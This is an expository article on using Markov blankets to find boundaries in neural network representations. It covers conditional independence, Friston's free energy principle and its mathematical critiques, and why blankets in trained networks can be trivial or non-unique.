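# Markov blankets as a way to find boundaries in neural representations

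## What a Markov blanket is and what it could separate in a neural network

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that statistically separates one part of a system from the rest. Given the values of the blanket, observing the outside provides no further information about the inside, and vice versa. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988, and statisticians use it to decide which variables matter for predicting a given one. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later used it more ambitiously, to mark the boundary between a living system and its surroundings.

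A researcher who runs a language model on a sentence can record thousands of numbers at every layer, but none of them is labeled. Markov blankets are one proposal for using statistics alone to find where one thing ends and another begins among these numbers. The "thing" might be a concept, a working part or something like an agent.

### Conditional independence and leakage

The definition rests on conditional independence. In the form that Pearl, Geiger and Verma gave it in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (1989), X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if

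P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) P(y | z)

for all values x and y, and every value z that has a positive probability. Put differently, someone who already knows Z cannot improve a prediction of X by finding out Y. Shoe size and reading skill rise together among schoolchildren, for instance, but among children of exactly the same age the relation more or less disappears, because age accounts for both.

Real data seldom satisfy the equation exactly, so it helps to have a measure of how badly it fails. Conditional mutual information is the usual one. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, writes it as the average, over all values of the three variables, of

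ln [ p(x, y | z) / ( p(x | z) p(y | z) ) ].

If X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the average of its logarithm is 0. Otherwise the average is positive. It is measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each) if the logarithm is natural. Unlike a correlation, it also measures nonlinear dependence. When X is the inside of a proposed blanket, Y the outside and Z the blanket itself, this average is the leakage, meaning the information that inside and outside still share once the blanket is given, and it is zero for an exact blanket.

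### Which variables belong to the blanket

A Markov blanket of a variable is any set of other variables that makes that variable conditionally independent of all the rest. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) notes that the set of all other variables always qualifies, because it leaves none outside. The interesting object is a Markov boundary, which is a blanket that stops being one if any variable is removed. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) gives an example of an eight-variable network in which variables 2, 3, 4 and 6 form a blanket of variable 8, but 2, 3 and 4 suffice, so the larger set is not a boundary. Many authors use "Markov blanket" to mean the minimal set. A variable can have more than one boundary.

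If a graph of the system is available, one can read a blanket from it. In a directed acyclic graph, arrows run from each variable (a "parent") to the variables that depend directly on it (its "children"), and no path of arrows leads back to where it started. Under Pearl's rule, a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents together form a blanket. In a simple chain, these are just the variable's two neighbours. Pearl and colleagues warn that the rule does not always give the smallest blanket.

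The least obvious members of a node's Markov blanket are its children's other parents. A toy example from Pearl and Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, shows why they are needed. Someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings whenever at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, so the result of one doesn't help predict the other. Once you hear the bell, three equally likely outcomes remain (both heads, or heads on just one), and the first coin shows heads with probability 2/3. If you then learn that the second coin landed tails, the first must be heads. If the second landed heads, the probability for the first drops back to 1/2. This drop is called explaining away, because one cause is enough to account for the effect and so makes the other less likely.

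The first coin, our target, has no parents and one child, the bell. The bell alone is not a blanket, because once you know whether it rang, the second coin carries information about the first. The mutual information between the coins is 0.131 nats given the bell, compared with exactly zero when the bell is ignored. The blanket must therefore also include the second coin, the bell's other parent.

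That example has no variables outside the blanket. Pearl and Russell's main example, which is slightly larger, has one. The season affects both the sprinkler and the rain, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The sprinkler's blanket consists of the season (its parent), the wet pavement (its child) and the rain (the child's other parent). Slipperiness is outside because, once we know the pavement is wet, it adds no information about the sprinkler. By the same rule, *Using Markov Boundary Approach for Interpretable and Generalizable Feature Selection* (2023) places allergy in the boundary of lung cancer in a small medical network because the two conditions share an effect, although no arrow joins them.

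Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe how conditioning on one variable, Z, changes the dependence between two others, X and Y. If Z is in the middle of a chain (X → Z → Y) or is a common cause (X ← Z → Y), X and Y are dependent but become independent after conditioning on Z. If Z is a common effect (X → Z ← Y), X and Y are independent until we condition on Z, which makes them dependent.

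Pearson found the common-effect pattern in a simulation of chemical spots that grow, divide and compete for material. He compared the concentration inside each spot with that in a ring just outside it. The two shared 0.075 nats of information with nothing held fixed, and 0.130 nats given the flux of chemicals across the spot's edge. He attributes the increase to the fact that a diffusive flux depends on the difference between the two concentrations, which makes it a common effect of inside and outside, like the bell. When he conditioned on the concentrations at the edge instead, the shared information fell to 0.061 nats. So a quantity that looks like a natural boundary can be a poor blanket, and adding variables to a candidate blanket can increase the leakage.

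The rule is shorter for undirected graphs, which have plain lines in place of arrows. *A survey on independence-based Markov networks learning* (2011) explains that a variable's blanket in such a graph is its set of neighbours. The other parents don't have to be listed separately because they are already neighbours. For example, drawing the coins and the bell without arrows requires a line between the two coins to represent the dependence that the bell creates. With that line, the drawing no longer shows that the coins were independent to begin with.

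### A Gaussian chain

This is easy to compute with Gaussian variables. In the chain E – B – I, the external variable E and the internal variable I are connected only through the blanket B. If each variable has variance 1 and adjacent variables correlate at 0.8, then E and I correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because correlations multiply along such a chain. Most researchers would call that a strong relationship, and it amounts to 0.26 nats of mutual information.

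The partial correlation is the correlation that remains between E and I after one subtracts from each of them whatever B predicts. Here it is

(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0 / 0.36 = 0.

B is an exact blanket. The same fact appears in the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the matrix of covariances:

| | E | B | I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **E** | 2.78 | −2.22 | 0 |
| **B** | −2.22 | 4.56 | −2.22 |
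| **I** | 0 | −2.22 | 2.78 |

The entry linking E and I is 0.64 in the covariance matrix but zero in the precision matrix. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021) state the general result in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*. For a Gaussian distribution, a group of variables B is a blanket between two other groups exactly when every entry of the precision matrix that links those two groups is zero. We can therefore find a blanket among Gaussian variables by looking for such a block of zeros in the precision matrix.

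An exact zero can disappear, though, when B is measured with noise. If the researcher has only a noisy reading that correlates with B at 0.9, the partial correlation of E and I given that reading is about 0.25, and the leakage is 0.033 nats, down from the original 0.26. The researcher then has to decide whether that leakage is small enough to call this a boundary. A second limitation matters more for neural networks, whose activity is generally not Gaussian. Outside the Gaussian case, a zero in the precision matrix rules out only a linear relationship, so the two variables may still depend on each other in some other way.

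### What the variables are in a neural network

Looking for a Markov blanket in a neural network requires first choosing the variables. The obvious candidates are activations, the numbers that the network's units output for a given input. One layer of a large language model produces thousands of them for every word or word fragment. In the simplest case, a trained network gives the same activations each time it receives the same input, so the randomness has to come from the inputs. Researchers run the network on a large collection of texts or images and treat each unit's activation as a random variable over that collection. A different collection may therefore give a different blanket, even for the same network.

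An embedding is a vector that a trained model uses to represent a word, a sentence or some other object. Words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors, so people talk about distances and neighbourhoods in embedding space.

Because single activations are often hard to interpret, many researchers prefer to think in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers often take it to correspond to a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of units. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, but the features' directions then overlap. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space if their directions lie 120 degrees apart, but a value of 1 for one feature then produces a reading of −0.5 along each of the other two. The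 network can tolerate this interference as long as only a few features are active at once.

Superposition makes it harder to find Markov blankets among individual units. One unit can take part in many features, and two units that both carry a bit of the same feature will correlate even if everything else they represent is unrelated. Researchers often try to undo this mixing with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model trained to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, which it learns from the data. They hope that each entry corresponds to one feature. One can then test for independence among dictionary entries rather than units, but the result depends on the dictionary, which can change from one training run to another.

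### What a blanket might enclose

People who talk about boundaries in a representation have had at least three different targets in mind.

The most ambitious thing a blanket could separate is an agent-like subsystem, a part of the network that takes in information, keeps a state of its own and acts on the rest. Friston's framework divides the blanket into sensory and active states to describe such a subsystem. Da Costa and colleagues give the examples of a cell membrane and of the sensory receptors and muscles that bound a nervous system. In an artificial network, nobody knows in advance which units would play the sensory and active roles, or whether any do. Finding a blanket would not show that it encloses an agent, since the bell and the second coin form a blanket around the first coin, which is not an agent. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021)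 make the philosophical version of this objection. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are a tool for describing independences in a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries between an agent and its environment. They argue that claims about Friston blankets need extra philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics does not supply. The objection seems right, though it leaves open whether a blanket could be useful evidence of an agent when combined with other evidence.

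A more modest search looks for the Markov boundary of a single variable, such as an activation, a dictionary entry or a word. This is close to Pearl's original use, and it yields a list of variables that suffice to predict the chosen one. The question is well posed, but applying it to a concept assumes that the concept already has its own variable. If superposition has spread the concept over hundreds of units, the boundary of any one of them is little help in finding where the concept ends.

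The remaining target is a group of components, such as units, dictionary entries or attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text). The search looks for components that depend heavily on one another and connect to the rest of the network through a few intermediaries. It is harder because neither the inside nor the blanket is given. Each component can go inside, in the blanket or outside, so even 20 components allow about 3.5 billion assignments.

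A group with a good statistical blanket need not be a working part of the network, either. Averin and colleagues note that chains and common causes produce the same independences, so passive observation cannot always show which way influence runs. Pearl and Russell make a related distinction between seeing and doing. If you see that a sprinkler is on, you can infer that the season is probably dry, but not if you turned it on yourself. Measuring leakage is a form of seeing, so to learn what a group of components does, a researcher has to intervene, for example by ablation, which means removing the group's activity and watching how the output changes.

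All three targets differ from a geometric boundary, which is probably what most people picture first, because a Markov blanket divides variables while a geometric boundary divides points. In a space with one axis per unit, each input produces an activation vector, which is a point. If a surface has the vectors for pictures of cats on one side and those for pictures of dogs on the other, it is a boundary between two classes of points. The variables that a Markov blanket divides are the axes of this space. Similarly, a tight cluster of animal words in an embedding space shows that their vectors are close together, but not whether any set of variables screens off some variables from others.

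Rotating the axes preserves the distances between points, and any surface between two classes turns with the points, but independence between variables is generally lost. In the Gaussian chain, for example, replacing E and B with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, is a 45-degree rotation. The partial correlation between E and I given B is 0, but after the rotation, the partial correlation between the sum and I given the difference is 0.78.

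## Friston's formalism and the conditions under which blankets exist

The blankets described so far belong to a probability distribution that does not change over time. Friston wants to derive a blanket from dynamics, meaning which parts of a system influence which others as time passes. If the derivation worked in general, one could find statistical boundaries from a system's wiring alone. Mathematicians have argued in print since 2020 about whether it does, and much of the disagreement depends on whether one conditions on the blanket's present value or on its whole history.

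### The particular partition

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, start from a system whose variables change through a deterministic part, the flow, plus random noise. They sort the variables into four groups. Internal states (i) belong to the thing of interest and external states (e) to its surroundings. Between them lie the sensory states (s) and the active states (a), which together form the blanket. Friston calls this the particular partition, because it picks out a "particle", his word for the internal states together with their blanket. In its simplest form, the groups obey

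de/dt = f_e(e, s, a) + noise

ds/dt = f_s(e, s, a) + noise

da/dt = f_a(s, a, i) + noise

di/dt = f_i(s, a, i) + noise

and each group has its own noise, independent of the noise in the others. External states do not appear in the equations for active or internal states, and internal states do not appear in those for external or sensory states. This absence of direct influence is sparse coupling. In a single-celled organism, the paper's example, the internal states are those inside the cell, the membrane supplies the sensory states and the protein filaments beneath it supply the active ones.

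Friston and colleagues explain that dividing the blanket into sensory and active states gives the smallest partition that allows one-way influence across it, inwards through sensory states and outwards through active ones.

### What the free energy principle claims

The free energy principle is Friston's claim that anything that has such a partition and persists will look as though its internal states were inferring the external ones. The usual argument relies on a steady state, a probability distribution that stays the same while the individual variables keep changing.

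If the blanket holds at steady state, each value of the blanket has a corresponding most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. Friston and colleagues stipulate that the most likely internal state encodes that distribution. Variational free energy is the negative log probability of the particle's own states plus a measure of the mismatch between the encoded distribution and the true one. Because the stipulation makes the mismatch zero, one can rewrite the average tendency of internal and active states to move towards more probable values as a tendency to reduce free energy. Friston and colleagues regard the free energy principle, like the principle of least action in physics, as a way of describing things rather than a falsifiable theory of how they behave.

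For Gaussian systems, Da Costa and colleagues worked out when the expected internal state determines the expected external state. This requires that any two blanket values that give the same expected internal state also give the same expected external state. The Gaussian chain E – B – I with correlations of 0.8 meets this condition. Given B, the best guess for both E and I is 0.8 times B, so the expected internal state matches the expected external state perfectly, though this is inference only in a weak sense. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) point out in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that linear systems can have such a map with or without a Markov blanket, so finding one is not evidence of a boundary.

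### From missing couplings to independence

The argument needs the blanket to hold at steady state, and sparse coupling is meant to supply it. A small linear system is the easiest place to check:

dx = −A x dt + √2 dW.

Here x is a list of variables, A is a matrix of couplings and dW stands for independent random kicks. A negative entry in row j and column k means that variable j follows variable k. The steady state is Gaussian, and its covariance matrix Σ solves

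AΣ + ΣAᵀ = 2 Id,

where Id is the identity matrix. Take three variables in a chain, with x1 outside, x2 as the blanket and x3 inside, and let neighbours influence each other equally:

A = [[2, −1, 0], [−1, 2, −1], [0, −1, 2]].

Because A is symmetric, Σ = A⁻¹ solves the equation, so the precision matrix is A itself. Its entry for x1 and x3 is zero because the two are not coupled. They have a correlation of 1/3, but their partial correlation given x2 is 0, so the blanket is exact.

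Now let influence run one way only, from x1 to x2 to x3:

A = [[1, 0, 0], [−1, 1, 0], [0, −1, 1]].

The ends still have no direct coupling in either direction. Solving the equation entry by entry gives the covariances

| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **x1** | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **x2** | 1/2 | 3/2 | 7/8 |
| **x3** | 1/4 | 7/8 | 15/8 |

Given x2, the covariance of the ends is 1/4 − (1/2 × 7/8) / (3/2) = −1/24, and their variances are 5/6 and 131/96, so the partial correlation is −1/√655, or about −0.04.

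So the blanket fails, but only slightly. The ends share 0.0008 nats when the blanket is held fixed, compared with 0.017 nats when nothing is. The size of this remaining dependence depends on how strongly the variables drive one another. Doubling the two couplings without changing the diagonal strengthens the partial correlation to −1/√22, about −0.21, and it approaches −0.58 as the couplings grow without limit.

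The leak exists because x3 responds to x2 with a delay, so x3 reflects where x2 was a moment ago. Suppose x2 is at zero now. If x1 is high, it has probably been pushing x2 up, so x2 was probably lower earlier. Since x3 is still responding to that earlier value, it is probably low too. x1 and x3 therefore remain dependent through the blanket's past, even when its present value is known.

The same example shows which step of the derivation breaks. At steady state one can split the flow into a part that moves towards more probable states and a "solenoidal" part that circulates among equally probable ones. In a linear system this gives

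J = (Q − Γ)H,

where J is the matrix of direct influences (here −A), Q describes the circulation, Γ is the strength of the noise and H is the precision matrix. The influence of x3 on x1 is then a sum of three terms. In the one-way chain they are −0.037, 0.220 and −0.183, which add up to zero. The direct influence is absent because a nonzero precision entry happens to cancel against the circulation.

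Friston and colleagues avoid this by defining sparse coupling more strictly, requiring every term in the sum to vanish separately. In a footnote, they set aside the "edge cases" in which nonzero terms cancel. Independence then follows, but only because it is built into the definition. The excluded cases include a plain one-way chain, one of the simplest possible models of sensing.

### The objections

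Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, noticed that Friston's papers had used the term "Markov blanket" for two different conditions. One was the pattern of missing influences in the flow, and the other was conditional independence at steady state. They proved with counterexamples that neither condition implies the other.

Their system has one variable in each of the four groups. When every permitted coupling is −2/3, the missing influences match Friston's pattern exactly, yet the partial correlation between the external and internal variables, given both blanket variables, is 0.15. To show the converse, they set most couplings to −1/2 and let the internal and external variables influence each other directly, with a strength of about −0.08 chosen to make the steady-state independence exact. The second example may matter more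 to anyone searching recorded data, because it means that a perfect statistical blanket can surround a group that the outside influences directly.

Ruling out all circulation between the groups would restore Friston's result, but Biehl and colleagues showed that sensory states could then no longer influence internal states directly. Without such circulation, influence between two groups must run both ways or not at all, and the particular partition does not allow internal states to influence sensory states. The four groups would form a chain from external to sensory to active to internal, and Biehl and colleagues doubt that the names "sensory" and "active" would still fit.

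Biehl and colleagues also disproved the original mathematical claim about inference by showing that the distribution the internal states supposedly encode can be arbitrarily far from the true one. Later versions of the theory use the most likely internal state given the blanket, so the disproof does not apply to them. But that state is computed from the blanket, so it is unclear why the internal states, rather than the blanket, should be said to encode anything. Biehl and colleagues leave open whether the general ideas can be repaired.

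Aguilera and colleagues asked how often blankets occur. They studied linear systems with weak couplings and expanded the precision matrix in powers of the coupling strength. With noise of unit strength, the leading contribution to the entry that links inside and outside is

−¼ (C_es C_is + C_ea C_ia),

where C_es is the strength with which the sensory state drives the external one, and so on. Leakage thus appears as soon as one blanket variable drives both sides. If both couplings are 0.1, the entry is only about −0.0025, so weakly coupled systems have good approximate blankets. Exact ones require symmetric couplings or values that happen to cancel. The one-way chain escapes this leading term, since its middle variable drives only one end, and its leakage enters at the fourth power of the coupling.

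Aguilera and colleagues argue that living things fit these conditions poorly, because an organism does not sense its environment in the same way that it acts on it. Their point seems at least as strong for a feedforward neural network, where influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. They also argue that the inference claim rests on confusing the average rate of change at a given blanket value with the rate at which the average changes, and that the latter depends on the system's history.

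### Exact conditions for Gaussian systems

One of several replies from Friston's side, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), narrows the claim to blankets that arise from sparse flows and concedes that early formulations did not make this explicit. This answers the counterexample in which inside and outside interact directly, but not the one in which the flow is sparse and the blanket still fails.

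Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, deal with that case. They accept that sparse coupling is not enough and derive what else a Gaussian steady state needs. If internal state i has no direct influence on external state e, the two are conditionally independent exactly when

Σ_t Q_et H_ti = 0,

where the Σ here denotes a sum over every variable t other than e. In the one-way chain this sum is 0.037.

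Heins and Da Costa then argue that large systems may often come close to meeting the condition. If each variable interacts only with its neighbours, most entries of Q and H are zero, and in high dimensions the nonzero entries of one will rarely line up with those of the other. They acknowledge that this depends on what one assumes about real couplings. Assuming that variables interact only with their neighbours is natural for molecules or a flock of birds, but much less so for a network layer in which every unit can feed every unit of the next.

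Da Costa and colleagues had instead assumed the blanket in 2021. They begin with a Gaussian steady state whose precision matrix already has the required block of zeros, and their results then hold for a broad range of processes, including nonlinear ones. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish whether any given system has a blanket. Pearson treats that as a separate question in his simulated chemical spots. He regards a slowly changing blanket and a split between sensory and active states as features that might make independence possible, and tests for independence separately.

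### Blankets over whole paths

The most important reply is to condition on the blanket's entire path, meaning all its values over a stretch of time, rather than its value at one moment. This completely fixes the problem with the one-way chain. The path of x3 depends only on the past of x2 and x3's own noise, so once the path of x2 is known, x1 provides no further information about x3.

Friston and colleagues show that sparse coupling makes paths independent, given the blanket's path and the system's initial state. This result does not require a steady state. By 2023, some of the theory's developers preferred to define blankets over paths. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, calls a blanket over paths the proper way to separate a thing from everything else. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) uses this kind of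 blanket to define a particle, and at least one algorithm for finding blankets in simulated systems relies on it.

In *The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles*, Sakthivadivel (2026) considers a system in which the outside drives the sensory states, the sensory states drive the inside, the inside drives the active states, and the active states drive the outside. Each group has independent noise. The paper proves that if the inside and outside are independent at the start, given the blanket, then their whole histories are independent given the blanket's history.

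The proof works because no blanket variable takes a push from both inside and outside. If one did, its movements would be a common effect of the two sides and would make them dependent, like the bell that rings for either coin. This is what happens in the symmetric chain, where x2 follows both x1 and x3. At any single moment x2 screens them off exactly. But suppose you have watched x2 rise for a while and then learn that x1 was low the whole time. You would infer that x3 was probably high. The two chains therefore come out in opposite ways:

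| | Ends given x2 now | Ends given x2's whole history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Symmetric chain** | independent | dependent |
| **One-way chain** | dependent | independent |

Sakthivadivel also gives the condition under which a path blanket is a blanket at a single moment. For any function of the present inside state and any function of the present outside state, the best predictions from the blanket's whole history must be uncorrelated across all histories that end at the same present value. The one-way chain fails this condition because x2 may have reached its present value by rising or by falling, which changes the best prediction for both ends.

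Da Costa is more optimistic about the link between the two kinds of blanket. He cites simulations in which systems with path blankets also had steady-state blankets, and describes a "sparse coupling conjecture" that this holds in any sufficiently high-dimensional, nonlinear system. As of his thesis, the conjecture had only partial proofs.

Path blankets answer the objection about steady states, but they are awkward to use for detecting boundaries. With a blanket of 100 variables recorded over 1,000 time steps, a researcher has to condition on 100,000 numbers. Path blankets also add little when the pattern of direct influences is already known, because path independence follows from that pattern and a researcher can identify the boundary from it without any statistics.

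### Weak blankets in high dimensions

In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, Sakthivadivel (2022) tried to defend steady-state blankets by relaxing the condition for having one. He takes the sum that Heins and Da Costa require to be zero and calls it the blanket index. A system has a weak blanket if the index is small compared with its largest possible value. He argues that exact blankets are rare in small systems, but that nearly all large systems should have weak ones.

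The central theorem is a standard bound on averages of random numbers. Suppose the system has n variables, of which k are external and m internal. Divide each pair's index by its maximum possible size. The probability that this ratio exceeds ε for any pair is at most

2km exp(−(n − 1)ε² / 2).

With 1,000 variables, 400 on each side and ε = 0.1, the bound is far above 1, so it excludes nothing. With 4,000 variables and 1,600 on each side, the bound is about 1%. Layers of large language models have thousands of units, so the theorem would be of interest if its assumptions held for them.

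Those assumptions are demanding. The terms of the sum must be bounded, average to zero, and be roughly independent of one another, although a corollary allows limited dependence. Sakthivadivel defends the zero average on physical grounds, arguing that in a system with many timescales, fast interactions average out at the slower scale of measurement and leave most entries of Q at zero. But training adjusts a neural network's couplings together to serve a common objective, so there is no obvious reason to expect the terms to behave like independent draws centred on zero.

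The more serious problem, in my reading of the mathematics, would remain even if they did.

 

The theorem limits the index only relative to a maximum that grows with n. A true blanket requires the sum to be zero, but at n = 4,000 and ε = 0.1 it may still be about 400 times as large as the biggest single term allowed. If the terms are independent and of fixed size, the sum typically grows as the square root of n, so the actual dependence between inside and outside need not shrink. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that his result is relative.

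"Weak" also means that the blanket need not cover every variable. Only the variables one wants to measure need to be separate, and the rest may mix freely across the boundary. This is reasonable for an organism, which constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings. In a network, though, someone has to choose which variables to measure, and a different choice could produce a different boundary.

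### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish a Pearl blanket, which belongs to a model, from a Friston blanket, which is a boundary in the world. Their objection that the first is not yet the second applies even when the blanket is exact. A modeller who adds a variable or merges two may get a different Pearl blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues relate this distinction to the one between inference *with* a model, which a scientist does when studying a system, and inference *within* a model, which the system itself supposedly does. Only inference within a model could settle where an agent ends.

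Friston and colleagues treat a boundary as statistical because, they argue, physics describes systems probabilistically, so conditional independence is the only way to tell a thing's states from those of its boundary. Sakthivadivel (2022) goes further, arguing that a blanket must exist between any two distinguishable systems because without one they would mix until their statistics were the same. The one-way chain is a counterexample. Its ends have variances of 1 and 15/8, so they are easily distinguished, yet x2 does not screen them off from each other at steady state.

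Path blankets are the theory's best answer to Bruineberg and colleagues. If independence over paths reflects which variables directly influence which others, the blanket describes causal structure, which is a fact about the world. I think this only partly answers their criticism.

Before looking for a Markov blanket, someone has to choose the system's variables and write down its equations. A large system will usually allow many partitions with the pattern of influences that a blanket requires, and most of them don't enclose anything that people would call an agent.

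*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies Friston's theory to product design, distinguishes the Markov blanket, a formal property of a graph with no physical meaning, from the further interpretation of it as the surface of a cup. That interpretation is fairly safe for a cup because the variables are places in space, so the blanket is a set of places through which all influence must pass. But the units of a neural network have no comparable location.

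Suppose a researcher records one layer's activations over a large collection of texts, fits a Gaussian model, and finds a few units that screen off a group of units from the rest of the layer. This is a useful and modest result if the few units are read as a Pearl blanket. It means that, within the fitted model and for similar texts, the rest of the layer adds no information about the group once the activations of those few units are known. The claim can still be wrong if the model fits badly.

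Reading a proposed blanket as a Friston blanket requires much more. A snapshot of one layer contains no dynamics, and Biehl and colleagues' second example shows that exact independence in a snapshot is compatible with direct influence. Successive layers or successive words could stand in for time, but the theorem about paths also requires independent noise in each group. An ordinary trained network lacks this noise because its only randomness comes from its inputs, which can affect both the inside and the outside. To support the stronger reading, a researcher would have to change the activity outside the group and check that the effects reach the inside only through the proposed blanket.

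## Why blankets in a trained network can be trivial or non-unique

Markov blankets in a trained network would be hard to interpret even if a researcher had unlimited data and could compute every leakage exactly. Some blankets exist because of the network's architecture, whatever it has learned, and others exist only because the network is deterministic. A single unit can also have many equally good boundaries, and most of these change if one describes the same activity in different coordinates.

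### Blankets that come with the architecture

In a simple feedforward network, each layer computes its activations only from those of the previous layer. Layer 3 can therefore influence layer 5 only through layer 4, so the whole of layer 4 is a blanket between them. *A Chain Graph Interpretation of Real-World Neural Networks* (Shen and Cremers, 2020) treats a network as a graph of random variables in which each layer depends only on its "parent" layers. If a skip connection runs from layer 3 to layer 5, layer 3 also becomes a parent of layer 5, and layer 4 no longer separates them.

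If each unit in a network is random given its parents, we can use Pearl's rule to read a unit's Markov blanket from the graph. The blanket consists of the unit's parents, its children and its children's other parents. In a network with 1,000 units per layer and every possible connection between adjacent layers, a unit in a middle layer has 1,000 parents and 1,000 children, and the children's other parents are the remaining 999 units in its own layer. This blanket of 2,999 units is correct, but it does little to show where a concept or a working part ends.

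Language models have a similar blanket. Most of them are transformers, which split a text into tokens (words or word fragments) and keep one vector for each token position. Each layer adds its results to these vectors, and the running totals make up the residual stream. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the residual stream at any one layer, taken over all token positions, determines the model's prediction for the next token, regardless of how the stream came to have those values.

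They also tested this by intervening on a small model, SmolLM2-135M. They ran it on the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and copied its residual stream into a run on a question about the language of France. The model then answered "Canberra", with exactly the same next-token probabilities as in the Australian run. This happened at all 30 layers, and at all 24 layers of a second model.

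The proof uses only the order in which a transformer performs its operations, so it also holds for random weights. A researcher who finds that a full layer screens off earlier layers from later ones has therefore learned only about the network's architecture. An untrained copy of the network is a useful control, because any blanket that also appears there can't be a product of learning.

The vector at one token position is not enough to form a blanket between the input text and the model's next word. For example, in "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is", the vector at the last position is the same before the first layer, because it encodes only the word "is" and its place in the sentence. The next word differs because the vectors at the other positions carry information about the country. Deeper in the model, the last vector contains some of that information, but attention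 heads in every later layer can still add more from the other positions.

Qasim and colleagues show how much a model relies on these connections. When they restricted SmolLM2-135M to the most recent 128 positions, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 26.5 to 38.2. With 32 positions, it rose to 135.4.

### One neuron as a blanket for the whole network

An ordinary trained network has no randomness of its own, so all the variation in a recording of its activations comes from its inputs. Sampling the next word at random doesn't change this much, because the sampled word joins the text and the activations are still a function of the text. Shen and Cremers describe graphical models with deterministic hidden units as an "atypical degenerate regime".

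The definition of a blanket is very easy to satisfy in this regime. If a set of variables determines a unit's value, no other variable can improve a prediction made from that set, so the set is a blanket for the unit.

As an extreme case, suppose a researcher runs a model on 10,000 different prompts and records one activation per neuron for each. Suppose also that one neuron takes a different value every time, even if only in the sixth decimal place. Its value then identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines every other activation. If the prompts are equally likely, this neuron carries all ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats of information about which prompt the model received. Given its value, every other activation is constant, so the leakage between any two groups of the remaining neurons is exactly zero. In this dataset, one neuron is therefore formally a blanket for the whole network.

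If a single neuron is a Markov blanket of every other neuron, it is also a Markov boundary of any other neuron whose activation varies, because removing it leaves the empty set, which is not a blanket. If 5,000 neurons all have this property, each has 4,999 different one-neuron boundaries.

With enough prompts, a single neuron's value would eventually repeat, since a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values. But a few neurons together have far more possible combinations, and whole vectors almost never repeat. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard transformer with smooth activation functions gives different prompts different vectors at the last token position. This holds with probability one for randomly chosen starting weights, and remains true after training by gradient descent. They also compared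 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, in several models and found no collisions, which they defined as vectors less than 0.000001 apart. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last.

A single position can be a blanket in the statistics of recorded activity without being one in the network's wiring. After the first layer, the vector at the last position almost surely identifies the entire prompt, which fixes the vectors at all other positions. But if a researcher changes the vector at an earlier position and leaves the last one alone, the output can change, because later layers take both as input. No natural prompt produces that combination of vectors, so passive recordings would never reveal the dependence.

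Researchers had the same problem before anyone tried to find blankets this way, when they measured how much information a layer carries about the input. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that, in a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, this quantity is infinite if the inputs vary continuously. If the inputs come from a finite dataset, it is a constant that almost never depends on the weights. For one network used in earlier studies, with 4,096 equally likely inputs, the constant is ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats at every layer, before and after training.

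Those earlier studies had nevertheless reported that the information falls during training. They had sorted each neuron's output into bins, and Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the result depended on the size of the bins. With very small bins, the curve settled at 8.3 nats. The coarser bins had detected geometric clustering instead of the statistical dependence they were meant to measure, because training moved the vectors for inputs of the same class closer together.

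Leakage can also be infinite. Let X and Z be independent Gaussian variables and let a third unit compute Y = X + Z. Given Z alone, Y determines X exactly, so X and Y share infinite information. Given both X and Z, Y is fixed and the leakage is zero. The measure is not much help in ranking approximate boundaries if adding one variable to the blanket can take it from infinity to zero.

### Copies and the intersection property

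Even without the prompt-identifying neuron, a variable can have several Markov boundaries if two other variables carry the same information about it. Let A be a fair coin, let B be an exact copy of A, and let T be a target that agrees with A 90% of the time. A and T share 0.37 nats of mutual information. Once either A or B is known, the other adds no information about T. Both {A} and {B} are therefore Markov boundaries of T, and no statistical test can favour one over the other.

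The copies violate the intersection property, which guarantees that Markov boundaries are unique. Under this property, if T is independent of A given B, and independent of B given A, then T is independent of A and B together. (The full version allows conditioning on other variables throughout.) The copies satisfy both premises but not the conclusion. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) reviews when the property holds. The property always holds if every combination of values has a positive probability, but copies don't meet that condition because A and B never differ. More generally, the property fails whenever some non-constant variable is a function of A and, separately, a function of B.

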